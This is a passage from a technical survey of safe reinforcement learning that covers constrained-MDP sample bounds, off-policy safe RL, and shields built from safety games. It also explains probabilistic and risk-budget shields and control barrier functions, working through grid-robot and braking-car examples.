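| Algorithm | What it guarantees about the cost | Samples | Needs a simulator |
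|---|---|---|---|
| PD-ANPG | Average violation at most $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | Yes |
| C-NPG-PDA | No violation on average | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ | No |
| RPG-PD | Last policy is safe | $\varepsilon^{-14}$ | Yes |
| Log barrier | Every policy is safe, with high probability | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ | No |

The sample bound for safety throughout training is larger than C-NPG-PDA's by a factor of $\varepsilon^{-2}$, which is 100 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. But these are upper bounds for different classes of policies, and some of the differences may come from the proofs. For instance, the bound for a safe last policy is far worse than the bound for safety throughout, even though a safe last policy is a weaker guarantee. Ni and Kamgarpour leave open whether the $\varepsilon^{-6}$ rate is unavoidable.

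The result also requires that a policy near the limit can always move away from it in some direction. Without this assumption, the margin can become exponentially small and the number of samples enormous.

Without a safe starting policy, some early violations are hard to avoid, but their total can stay small. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, start with a large safety margin and reduce it as the estimates improve. The cost regret of their algorithm, FlexDOME, grows at most logarithmically with the number of episodes $T$.

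The drawback is that FlexDOME learns more slowly. Its total shortfall in reward grows as $T^{5/6}$, while the best earlier methods achieve $\sqrt{T}$ for both reward and cost. Halving the average shortfall per episode therefore takes FlexDOME 64 times as many episodes, compared with 4 times as many for the earlier methods. However, the earlier methods only guarantee convergence for an average of their policies, whereas FlexDOME's last policy also converges.

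*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) also allows violations during exploration and bounds their total. It limits the expected cost of each step, so a low-cost step cannot offset a high-cost one. It assumes only that some safe policy exists from the starting state.

Prior knowledge of the environment can replace some of the data that is dangerous to collect. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) randomly generate many models of the dynamics consistent with what the agent knows, and accept a policy only if it meets a stricter version of the cost limit in all of them. If at least one model is close enough to reality, the policy is also safe in the real environment. They prove that, with high probability, every episode's policy meets the limit on expected cost and that the agent finds a near-optimal policy after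 a finite number of episodes.

The guarantee requires an initial model with a known bound $B$ on its error, and at least one policy that is safe for any error within that bound. It can also require many random models. With four state variables and 95% confidence, the formula gives at least 9,000 at $B = 2$ and about 200 million at $B = 3$. Generating these models takes computing time but no environment steps, and Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice. They also tested a version with a small collection of neural networks on Safety Gym and on a real robot. The proof, however, covers only models based on Gaussian processes, a statistical method that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction.

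### Reusing old data

Off-policy methods keep past steps in a replay buffer, but these steps come from policies that visited different states, a problem known as distribution shift.

Kim and Oh (2023), in *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk*, combine a replay buffer with a trust region. Let $\mu$ be the policy that produced the stored data, $\pi$ the current policy and $\pi'$ the new one. Their surrogate is

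$$J_C(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\mu},\,a\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi'(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)}\,A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\right].$$

The first term, the current cost, still comes from fresh data. Only the predicted change relies on the buffer. Its error is at most

$$\frac{4\gamma\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D(\mu,\pi')\,D(\pi,\pi'),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute cost advantage and $D$ is the largest total variation distance in any state. If the data are on-policy, both distances are the same. Suppose the new policy is 0.07 away from the current one, but 0.3 away from the policy behind the stored data. The error bound is then more than four times as large as with fresh data, and restoring it would mean reducing the step to about a quarter.

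The algorithm makes this adjustment automatically, using average KL divergences. In the experiments, $\delta = 0.001$, so an update can use the full 0.001 if the buffer matches the current policy. The limit falls to 0.00038 when the KL divergence between the buffer and the current policy is 0.001, and to 0.00008 when it is 0.01, so very old data allow hardly any change to the policy.

The method limits conditional value-at-risk, the average cost of the worst episodes. Kim and Oh assume that episode costs follow a normal distribution, so the average for the worst 12.5% is the mean cost plus about 1.65 standard deviations. The algorithm can estimate both quantities from stored data, but the normality assumption is doubtful when most episodes have zero cost and a few are disastrous.

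The algorithm updated the policy after every 1,000 new steps. For point and wheeled robots, each update used 5,000 steps drawn from a buffer of 50,000, and for legged robots it used 20,000 steps from a buffer of 100,000. Kim and Oh compared it with CPO, with their own earlier on-policy method and with two Lagrangian methods on simulated locomotion and navigation tasks. The off-policy versions had the fewest violations during training and the highest scores, defined as the reward divided by one plus the number of violations. One of these versions limited the expected cost, as CPO does, so its advantage over CPO is fairly direct evidence that reusing data helps.

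Feeding stored data to the on-policy method as if it were fresh increased violations. On a task where a point robot drives to goals, drawing larger batches of stored data reduced violations over training, from about 85,000 with 2,000 steps per update to 45,000 with 5,000 and 28,000 with 10,000. The larger batches required no extra environment steps, but the reward fell from 17.1 with the smallest batch to about 14.6 with the other two.

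## How a shield is computed from a known model

All the methods so far estimate cost from experience, which takes many samples. If developers already know how the environment can behave, a program can work out which actions could lead to harm before training starts, without taking any environment steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted this idea to reinforcement learning from work on reactive systems, such as controllers that respond continuously to their inputs.

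### The specification and the model

The computation takes a safety specification, which defines what must never happen, and an abstract model, which lists everything the environment might do after each action. It produces a set of allowed actions for each state.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. An agent opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. In the model, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and 0 to 1 litres flow out per second whether it is open or closed. The model contains no probabilities and does not cover energy use, which the agent has to learn about.

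They write the specification in linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for time. $G$ means "at every step" and $X$ means "at the next step", so the rule for closing the valve is

$$G\bigl((\text{open}\wedge X\,\text{close})\rightarrow (XX\,\text{close}\wedge XXX\,\text{close})\bigr).$$

If the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must still be closed two and three seconds from now. The same rule applies with "open" and "closed" swapped. The formulas $G(\text{level}>0)$ and $G(\text{level}<100)$ require the water level to always stay above 0 and below 100.

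Whether the valve may move depends on when it last moved as well as on the water level. Software therefore translates the formula into an automaton, a small state machine that records the relevant part of the past. Each state of the combined model pairs a tank state with an automaton state, so a rule about history becomes a list of unsafe states. The combined model for the tank has 602 states.

The resulting shield doesn't let the valve open when the level is above 93 litres. Three seconds of full inflow with no outflow add 6 litres, which would take a level of 94 to the forbidden 100. When the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the tank holds 4 litres, because the tank can lose 3 litres if the valve is closed for three seconds.

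Limits on movement also require memory. A car one metre from a wall is safe if it is parked but not if it is moving fast. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, calculate speed from two successive positions, acceleration from three, and so on. To enforce a limit on acceleration, the shield needs only the current position and the one before it, since each possible next position supplies the third. In general, the last $k$ positions are enough to enforce a limit on the $k$-th derivative of position, and Cano and colleagues prove that fewer are not always enough.

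### The safety game

The next step is to treat the environment as an opponent. In each turn of this safety game, the agent chooses an action and the environment then chooses any outcome that the model permits. Let $T(s,a)$ be the set of states that can follow action $a$ in state $s$. The algorithm first marks the unsafe states, $D_0$, and then repeatedly adds every state in which each action could lead to a marked one:

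$$D_{i+1} = D_i \cup \{\,s : \text{for every action } a,\; T(s,a) \text{ contains a state in } D_i\,\}.$$

The algorithm stops when a round marks no new states. The environment can force an accident from any marked state. The unmarked states form the winning region $W$, the safe state set. The shield allows action $a$ in state $s$ if every state in $T(s,a)$ belongs to $W$.

Suppose a robot carries parcels from cell 1 to cell 4 on the floor plan below and must move to a neighbouring cell at every step.

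| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 (icy) | 7 (icy) | 8 (stairwell) |

On the icy cells, the robot may slide one cell to the right whatever move it attempts. The robot can drive down the ledge between cells 1 and 5 but not back up. All other moves work as intended.

The algorithm starts by marking cell 8. In the first round it adds cell 7, where any move may end in a slide down the stairs. Cell 4 is also next to the stairwell, but it stays unmarked because the robot can safely move left. The second round adds cell 6, from which the robot may slide to cell 7. The third adds cell 5, which is dry but has no exit except cell 6. The fourth adds nothing, so the winning region is the top row.

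| Cell | Possible moves | Marked | Allowed moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right, down | never | right |
| 2 | left, right, down | never | left, right |
| 3 | left, right, down | never | left, right |
| 4 | left, down | never | left |
| 5 | right | round 3 | none |
| 6 | left, right, up | round 2 | none |
| 7 | left, right, up | round 1 | none |
| 8 | – | at the start | none |

The shield blocks the move from cell 1 to cell 5, although cell 5 is dry and at least three steps from the stairs. A check of only the next step would allow this move.

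### Pre-shields, post-shields and minimum interference

A pre-shield gives the agent the list of allowed actions before it chooses. In cell 3, the agent would receive "left, right". A post-shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces it only if it is unsafe. If the agent chose "down" in cell 3, the post-shield would substitute "left" or "right". The agent can also submit a ranking of actions, and the post-shield then executes the highest-ranked safe one. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Pranger and Könighofer point out that a post-shield works with any learning algorithm, while a pre-shield requires one that can accept a list of allowed actions.

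Alshiekh and colleagues require minimum interference from both types of shield, meaning that a shield may block an action only if allowing it could endanger safety. They prove that shields from the safety game meet this requirement. After any blocked action, the opponent can force a violation using only behaviour that the model permits. Some environment that fits the model gives all of this behaviour a positive probability. In that environment, the action creates a risk that no later choice can remove, so a shield that allowed the action would not be safe in every environment that fits the model.

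A shield with minimum interference can still intervene often, because the game ignores probabilities. It would block the same moves even if the robot slipped on the ice only once in a million steps. Shields with a risk threshold can allow such moves when the risk is small enough.

### What the guarantee assumes

Every state in the winning region has at least one allowed action, and every possible outcome of an allowed action is also in the region. An agent that starts there and takes only allowed actions therefore never leaves. This holds for any policy, so the safety guarantee also covers an untrained agent that picks allowed actions at random.

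The argument holds only if the agent starts in the winning region. A robot that starts in cell 5 has no allowed action, even though nothing has gone wrong yet. The shield then needs a fallback, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests either a fixed action, such as braking, or the least dangerous action available.

It also assumes that the model includes everything the real environment can do. Suppose the model leaves out the ice on cell 7. The algorithm then marks only cell 8, and the shield lets the robot drive from cell 3 down to cell 7, where it may slide into the stairwell. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, an observation that contradicts the model moves the game into a special state that counts as won from then on, so the shield stops blocking actions. A developer could instead use this state to trigger an alarm or an emergency stop.

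Adding behaviour that never occurs can make the shield too restrictive. If cell 4 is icy in the model and the robot can slide from there into the stairwell, the algorithm marks cell 4 in the first round. The robot stays safe but can never deliver its parcels. Coarse models often add such behaviour. A model that combined cells 3 and 7 into one state would have to include ice in both, which would again cut the robot off from cell 4. It is therefore safer to include too much behaviour than too little, but with enough spurious behaviour the winning region no longer contains the starting state and no shield exists.

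### When the agent misperceives its state

Even with a perfect model, the shield can allow an unsafe action if it looks up the wrong state. The robot is allowed to go right in cell 1 but only left in cell 4, so if its camera mistakes cell 4 for cell 1, the shield will let it go right.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single estimate of the state with a set of candidates. Conformal prediction uses labelled test images to make this set large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield then allows only actions that are allowed in every candidate state. If the candidates are cells 2 and 3, the robot can still go left or right, but if they are cells 1 and 4, it has no allowed action.

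Scarbro and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that stood in for an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network estimated which of 15 combinations of position and heading the robot was in. Compared with a shield that used only the network's single best estimate, the new shield generally reduced the chance that the robot would leave the taxiway or turn too far. At 95% coverage, the robot was also more likely to complete its run. At 99% and 99.5%, it got stuck so often that it was less likely to finish than with the single-estimate shield. The coverage guarantee holds only if the images during operation resemble the test images. Scarbro and colleagues leave a bound on the overall probability of failure to future work.

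Another approach includes the uncertainty in the game itself. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) defines the winning region over beliefs, which are probability distributions over the possible states. Absolute guarantees require knowing only which states are possible. But eight cells have 255 non-empty subsets, and each additional cell roughly doubles that number.

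### The cost of computing a shield

Solving a safety game takes time proportional to the number of states and transitions. Alshiekh and colleagues report solving their small models in two seconds or less. But every additional feature multiplies the number of states, so ten features with ten possible values each give ten billion states.

A shield also takes longer to compute when its limits depend on past positions. On a grid of about 65,000 positions, Cano and colleagues computed a shield with limits on speed, acceleration and the next two derivatives in 24 seconds. They handled the limits in order and discarded every sequence of positions that broke a lower-order limit. Without this shortcut, the computation did not finish within their 60-second cutoff. With a higher top speed and slightly looser limits, neither version finished in time.

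The most effective way to reduce the size of the model is to leave out features that are irrelevant to safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) does this for the arcade game Pac-Man, where the player collects dots and avoids ghosts. A full model of one maze has about $10^{50}$ states, mostly because it records which dots are left. The dots affect the score but not whether a ghost can catch the player, and leaving them out reduces the model to about $10^{12}$ states.

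The model was still too large to analyse at once, so Jansen and colleagues looked only ten steps ahead, analysed each decision separately and ignored ghosts too far away to matter. Analysing the largest maze took about five and a half hours on a single processor thread. Their shield limits the risk but does not rule it out. Because of the short horizon, it could not keep the player from being surrounded when there were three or four ghosts.

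Removing a feature from the model is safe only if the feature has no effect on safety. A parcel's destination doesn't affect whether the robot falls, but its weight may affect braking. If it does, a model without the weight would omit real behaviour, like the model without ice.

Writing the model also takes human effort. In Pranger and Könighofer's software, the developer describes the environment in a specialised modelling language and supplies a function that translates each observation into a state of the model. The software generates the model automatically for a collection of grid worlds. It lists every state explicitly, so it can handle only small state spaces.

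### Running the shield only where it is needed

For a finite model, the shield runs by table lookup, and *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) describes a way to compress the table for small embedded devices. A shield for continuous inputs may instead have to solve a logical problem at every step. In tests reported in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024), such a shield made episodes 31 to 40 times slower to compute, although it changed only 5% to 11% of the actions.

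Corsi and colleagues reduce this overhead by identifying in advance where the trained policy is safe without a shield. They first divide the possible inputs into regions and use random sampling to find those that seem safe. A verification program then tries to prove that the policy never chooses an unsafe action in these regions, and marks a region as unsafe if it finds a counterexample. Finally, the method merges the unsafe regions, about 60,000 on average, into fewer, larger ones, and the shield runs only in these during operation. The merged regions may include some safe inputs, which adds computing time but doesn't reduce safety.

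In the first test, an agent had to reach a target while avoiding obstacles. The five best policies had no collisions in 100 random trials, but the verification program found unsafe inputs for all five. With the new method, the shield was active for 29% to 45% of the steps, and the slowdown fell to 13 to 22 times. Verification took about two hours per policy. In a second test, on robot navigation, the slowdown fell from 4.4–4.8 times to 1.5–3.6 times. Corsi and colleagues skipped the formal proof in that test, so the only evidence that the unshielded regions were safe came from sampling.

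Any further update to the neural network would invalidate the proofs, so the method is better suited to a finished policy than to one still in training. Two hours of verification after each of 1,000 training updates would take about 12 weeks.

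## Shields that allow a limited risk

If every action carries some risk, an absolute shield cannot exist. Suppose the parcel robot's brakes can fail in any cell, after which it rolls into a random neighbouring cell. A few failures in a row can take the robot from any cell to the stairwell. The safety game ignores probabilities, so it has no winning region, however rare the failures are. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends putting the probabilities of such failures into the model and keeping the risk low, as a middle way between ignoring the failures and assuming the worst.

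### Threshold shields

Let $r_h(s)$ be the lowest probability, over all policies, of reaching an unsafe state within $h$ steps of state $s$. It is 1 if $s$ is unsafe. For safe states, $r_0(s)=0$ and

$$r_h(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,r_{h-1}(s'),\qquad r_h(s)=\min_a r_h(s,a).$$

The risk of an action is the average risk of the states it may lead to, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. A threshold shield allows action $a$ if $r_h(s,a)\le\varepsilon$. Computing the risks takes time proportional to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon $h$.

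In the floor plan example, suppose the robot's brakes work and it slides right on 10% of its moves from an icy cell. Moving down from cell 3 takes it to cell 7, where even the best next move has a 10% chance of ending in the stairwell. Moving down from cell 2 takes it to cell 6, from which it would have to slide twice in a row to reach the stairwell, so the risk is 1%. A shield with $\varepsilon=0.05$ allows the move from cell 2 and blocks the one from cell 3, whereas an absolute shield blocks both.

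The horizon $h$ has to be long enough to include the accident. The fall that starts in cell 2 takes three steps, so with $h=2$ the calculated risk would be zero. But an unlimited horizon makes the shield almost as strict as an absolute one, because an event with a small, constant chance at every step will eventually happen. Jansen and colleagues add that errors in a learned model accumulate over longer horizons. A natural choice for $h$ is the length of the mission or the battery life.

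If no action meets the threshold, the shield can choose the safest one. Another option, used in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is to allow any action whose risk is within a set distance of the lowest risk available.

Jansen and colleagues avoid the need for a fallback by using a relative threshold. Their shield allows an action if

$$\delta\, r_h(s,a)\le r_h(s),$$

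so at $\delta=0.5$ an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. At least one action always passes this test, but the rule sets no fixed limit on risk. If the safest action has a risk of 0.3, the shield allows risks of up to 0.6. If the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every risky action, however small the risk. The developer can also lower $\delta$ temporarily when the agent stops making progress.

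In Pac-Man tests, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84% with one ghost, from 4% to 40% with two, and from 1% to 7% with three. With four ghosts, the player never won. In a warehouse test with forklifts, most of the danger was near the exit. Shielding the eight crossings closest to the exit raised the success rate from 16% to 71%, and shielding more crossings made little difference.

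### How small risks add up

A threshold shield can approve every action and still let the total risk exceed the threshold. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives a four-step example in which the agent chooses at each step between action A, which is safe, and action B, which leads to an unsafe state with probability 0.1. The specification allows a total risk of 0.1, so the agent may use B once.

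At the first step, the shield allows B because the agent could choose A from then on, which would keep the total at 0.1. If nothing goes wrong, the same reasoning applies at the second step, and again at the third and fourth. An agent that always chooses B has a total risk of

$$1-0.9^4\approx0.34.$$

The article compares three rules that a shield could follow after the first step:

| Rule for B | What it gives up |
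|---|---|
| Allow B if the agent can still act safely afterwards | The limit on total risk |
| Allow B only if the agent has not used it before | Some freedom, since a past risk counts even if it did no harm; such rules are also hard to compute |
| Never allow B | Useful actions; in other problems, this kind of rule can block everything even though a safe policy exists |

The article favours allowing B whenever the agent can still act safely afterwards, because this interferes least. Its tests with a delivery drone had fewer violations at lower thresholds, but $\varepsilon$ does not limit the risk of the whole flight. Whether a risk that the agent has survived should still count depends on the specification. If the limit applies to the whole mission, that risk has to count, because a plan to use B twice has a risk of 0.19 from the outset.

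Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can make a violation likely under their shield too. They suggest a stricter alternative, which rates each action by its risk if the agent makes the worst possible choices afterwards. In the four-step example, this rule would block even A at the first step, because choosing B in the three remaining steps carries a risk of 0.27. The agent would have no action left, although always choosing A carries no risk.

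### A risk budget in the state

A shield can enforce a limit on total risk if it keeps track of how much risk the agent may still take. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add this budget, $q$, to the state. It starts at $p$, the highest acceptable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. At every step, the agent chooses an action and also assigns a budget $\alpha(s')$ to each state that may follow, subject to

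$$\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,\alpha(s')\le q \qquad\text{and}\qquad \alpha(s')\ge\beta(s').$$

The new budgets must not exceed the current one on average. Each next state $s'$ must also receive a budget of at least $\beta(s')$, an upper bound on the lowest risk any policy can achieve from $s'$. For an unsafe state, $\beta$ is 1.

In the four-step example with $p=0.1$, choosing B once uses up the agent's entire budget, because B leads to the unsafe state with probability 0.1 and that state needs a budget of 1. The budget in the next safe state is then zero, so the agent must choose A from then on. With $p=0.2$, the first use of B leaves 0.1 for the 90% of cases in which the agent stays safe, so the new budget is $0.1/0.9\approx0.11$. This is enough for a second use of B, after which the budget is about 0.012. The agent can then choose B with a probability of about 12% and A otherwise, since the method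 allows random mixtures of two actions.

The agent can also save its budget for situations where risk is most useful. Suppose it is equally likely to arrive in either of two corridors, and only one has a risky shortcut. With a budget of 0.1, it can assign 0.2 to the corridor with the shortcut and zero to the other. In Sootla and colleagues' method, by contrast, the remaining budget depends only on the costs the agent has incurred.

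The safety proof relies on these averages, which keep the expected budget at or below $p$. Since the budget is 1 in unsafe states, the probability of reaching one is also at most $p$. This holds for any policy that bases its choices on the current state and budget, including an untrained one, so the limit applies throughout training. However, the limit is per episode, so at $p=0.01$ a run of 1,000 episodes may still have ten accidents on average.

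Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the shield does not rule out the best safe policy. If $\beta$ is exact, the best policy in the enlarged problem earns as much as any policy that meets the limit, including policies that depend on the whole history. If $\beta$ is slightly too high, the agent may lose some reward, but this loss shrinks to zero as $\beta$ approaches its exact value, if some policy has a risk strictly below $p$.

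### Bounds that can be trusted

The safety guarantee fails if $\beta$ is too low. The standard way to compute $\beta$ is ordinary value iteration, which starts with a risk of zero for every safe state and then applies the recursion repeatedly. The estimates rise towards the true values, so stopping early underestimates the risk. For example, a machine that fails with probability 0.001 at every step and cannot be switched off will certainly fail at some point, but after 100 rounds its estimated risk is only about 0.095. A program that stops when the estimates change by no more than 0.001 per round would stop almost immediately.

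Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use interval iteration, which computes one estimate that approaches the true value from below and another that approaches it from above. It stops when the two are close enough, and the shield uses the upper one. Sound value iteration and optimistic value iteration also give reliable upper bounds, and none of the three algorithms is always the fastest. The bound must also ensure that every state has at least one action leading to states whose average bound is no higher than that state's own. Otherwise, the agent could reach a state where every action would exceed its risk budget.

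The method requires the transition probabilities of everything relevant to safety. A later method, ProSh, replaces this known model with a learned cost critic. The budget also enlarges the state and action spaces, which can slow learning.

### Comparison with constrained optimisers

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues trained PPO inside their shield on six small tasks and compared it with ordinary PPO, a Lagrangian version of PPO, and CPO. In four of the tasks, the agent crosses a grid with bombs or lava, and its moves sometimes go in the wrong direction. The fifth is a version of Pac-Man with one ghost. Its safety model leaves out the coins but still has more than 100,000 states. In the sixth, the agent keeps a video buffer filled but must not use the fast download setting too often. The allowed probability of a violation ranged from 0.1% to 5% per episode.

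The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training on every task. It earned the maximum reward, or close to it, on all four grid tasks, and did clearly better than CPO and the Lagrangian method in every case. Those two methods seemed to learn the constraint but did not reliably learn to earn reward. The shielded agent usually learned slightly more slowly than ordinary PPO. The difference was larger on the two lava tasks, where ordinary PPO quickly learned to go straight ahead and the shielded agent had to find a safer route.

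The comparison favours the shield, because it had the exact safety model and the other methods had to learn about safety from experience. The runs were also short, at 25,000 to 500,000 steps, whereas a single update in the original CPO experiments used at least 50,000. On the video task, 25,000 steps are about 625 full episodes, and a policy exactly at the 0.1% limit would have fewer than one violation on average in that many episodes. No method could measure such a risk from so little data. The results therefore show how valuable a known model is, but give little evidence of how CPO would perform with a normal amount of training.

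### What no shield can guarantee

An absolute shield makes every policy safe and never interferes with a policy that is already safe. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) proves that no shield can do both in every environment when the permitted risk is strictly between 0 and 1.

The counterexample can be pictured as a lift that takes a robot to one of two floors with equal probability. Each floor has a safe route and a fatal one, and the permitted risk is 50%. A policy that takes the fatal route on only one floor meets the limit, whichever floor it is. A shield that never interferes with policies that meet the limit must therefore allow the fatal route on both floors. But it then also allows a policy that takes the fatal route on both, which has a risk of 100%. The robot visits only one floor in each run, so the shield has no information about what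 the policy would have done on the other.

The risk-budget method avoids this conflict by requiring more information from the agent. Before the lift moves, the agent must divide its budget between the floors, and a budget of 0.5 is enough to allow the fatal route on only one of them. Heck and colleagues' theorem applies to shields that receive only the actions or action probabilities that the policy chooses along the way.

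Such a shield has to assume something about the situations that did not occur. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes that the policy would have acted as safely as possible in those situations. It adds up the extra risk the agent has taken and intervenes when the total exceeds the limit. In the four-step example, the shield correctly allows B only once, because there is only one way for the run to continue. In the lift example, it allows the fatal route on both floors. The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it cannot guarantee safety.

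A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other situations. It guarantees safety but blocks both fatal routes, and in Heck and colleagues' tests it was about as restrictive as an absolute shield.

Saturated shields, as Heck and colleagues call them, fall between these two. They are safe, but would become unsafe if they allowed any further policy. In the lift example, one such shield allows the fatal route only on the first floor, and another only on the second. Saturated shields always exist, but there is no general algorithm to compute one. Heck and colleagues instead start with a shield that allows only the safest actions and go through a log of the agent's past choices, allowing each one if the shield's worst-case risk stays within the limit. The order matters, because allowing less useful choices early in the log can leave too little of the permitted risk for better ones later.

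The shield can also grow during use, but only between episodes. If it changed during an episode, it could accept the fatal route on whichever floor the robot reached, and the policy's overall risk would again be 100%.

### How permissive a safe shield can be

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on a slippery corridor, a battery-powered device and two drone-delivery tasks. The table shows results at a permitted risk of 20% for an agent that maximises reward without regard to safety. The threshold shield is additive, meaning that it allows actions whose risk exceeds that of the safest action by no more than a fixed amount. "Allowed" is the share of the agent's choices that the shield did not change.

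| Task | Risk without shield | Absolute shield: allowed | Threshold shield: risk | Allowed | Shield built from a log: risk | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5% | 2% | 12.5% | 74% | 12.5% | 97% |
| Battery | 47.9% | 77% | 47.9% | 100% | 9.7% | 91% |
| Small drone task | 24.0% | 21% | 24.0% | 100% | 20.0% | 66% |
| Large drone task | 91.2% | 16% | 13.9% | 92% | 20.0% | 74% |

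With the threshold shield, the agent exceeded the limit on two of the four tasks, where the shield allowed every action. On the large drone task, this shield happened to be safer and more permissive than the shield built from a log, but only the log-based shield has a guarantee. An absolute shield can be very restrictive. In the corridor, it changed 98% of the agent's choices even though the agent was already within the limit.

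The gain is smaller with stricter limits. At a permitted risk of 1%, the shield built from a log allowed 22% of the choices on the small drone task, compared with 21% for the absolute shield. Even with the limit at 20%, it gained nothing on that task when the agent acted at random, probably because the shield stores its decisions by history and a random agent rarely repeats the same history. A simpler version that considers only the current state allowed 81% of the random agent's choices instead of 72%, but it was much more restrictive than the history-based shield on several other tests.

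The constructed shields used less than 500 megabytes of extra memory, and even the slowest could check about 700 choices per second. In most cases, 40,000 construction steps were enough to come close to the highest share of allowed choices.

### Computing risks during operation

Threshold shields usually look up risks in a table covering every state, although the agent may never visit most of them. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, calculate only the risks needed for the next decision. For example, when a robot enters a corridor, the shield starts calculating the risk of each way out of the junction at the far end. It considers every position that other moving agents might have reached by the time the robot arrives. If another agent makes a decision in the meantime, the shield can update the results.

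They tested this on a two-player version of the game Snake, where players decide only at crossings. Looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second even in the slowest case. At 20 steps, the average was still under a second, but the slowest case took about three. The time grows exponentially with this horizon, and at close to 30 steps the average was more than 10 seconds. The length of the snakes had little effect on the time, although the number of possible positions grows exponentially with length. With a horizon of 15, a simple learning agent lost no games through collisions during training. After training, it won 96 of 100 games with the shield still in place, compared with 54 for an agent that trained and played without one.

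Online shielding has no upper limit on calculation time, so the agent must be able to wait for a late result. It therefore suits a factory robot with minutes between decisions better than a car in traffic. If every state requires a decision, there is almost no time to calculate and the number of possible futures grows too quickly. A short horizon can also lead the agent into a position where every action is dangerous. Könighofer and colleagues' method evaluates each decision separately, so small risks can add up, as they do with a precomputed threshold shield.

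## Shields for continuous states and actions

The shields described so far check individual actions in individual states, which works only if there are finitely many of both. A robot's joint angles, speeds and motor forces vary continuously. Developers can divide each variable into intervals, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, has 11 state variables and 3 action variables, so ten intervals for each would give $10^{14}$ combinations. Wider intervals reduce this number, but the coarser model also shrinks the winning region. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, point out that Hamilton–Jacobi analysis, which computes safe state sets directly for continuous systems, also requires computation that grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

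The main alternatives to a tabular shield are control barrier functions, which describe a safe set with a formula, and backup-policy shields, which simulate only the action that the agent has just proposed. Both have to predict what an action will do, so their guarantees depend on how accurate that prediction is.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function $h(s)$ is zero or positive inside a chosen safe set and negative outside it. The shield allows an action $a$ if

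$$\dot h(s,a) \ge -\alpha\,h(s),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Deep inside the set, $h$ may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at the boundary not at all, so the system never leaves the set. If the agent's action $a_{\text{agent}}$ breaks the condition, the shield executes the closest action that satisfies it:

$$\min_a\;\|a-a_{\text{agent}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(s,a)\ge-\alpha\,h(s).$$

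For many machines, $\dot h$ is linear in the action, so the problem is a quadratic program, which standard software solves fast enough to use at every step.

Suppose a car drives towards a wall at speed $v$, from a distance $D$, and can brake at up to 5 m/s². A suitable barrier function is $h = D - v^2/10$, the distance that would remain if the car braked fully from now on. Its rate of change is $-v(1+a/5)$, so the condition becomes

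$$a \le 5\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v}-1\right).$$

The table shows the result for a car moving at 10 m/s whose agent outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s², with $\alpha = 0.5$ per second.

| Distance to wall | $h$ | Highest allowed acceleration | Executed acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 40 m | +5 m/s² | +2 m/s² |
| 30 m | 20 m | 0 | 0 |
| 24 m | 14 m | −1.5 m/s² | −1.5 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

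Full braking makes $\dot h$ zero, so at least one action always satisfies the condition. The simpler function $h = D$ would not guarantee this, because its rate of change is $-v$ whatever the acceleration, so the condition would not make the car brake until it was too late. Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding (Student Abstract)*, describe this as a common failure of one-step barriers in systems where a control affects safety only after a delay.

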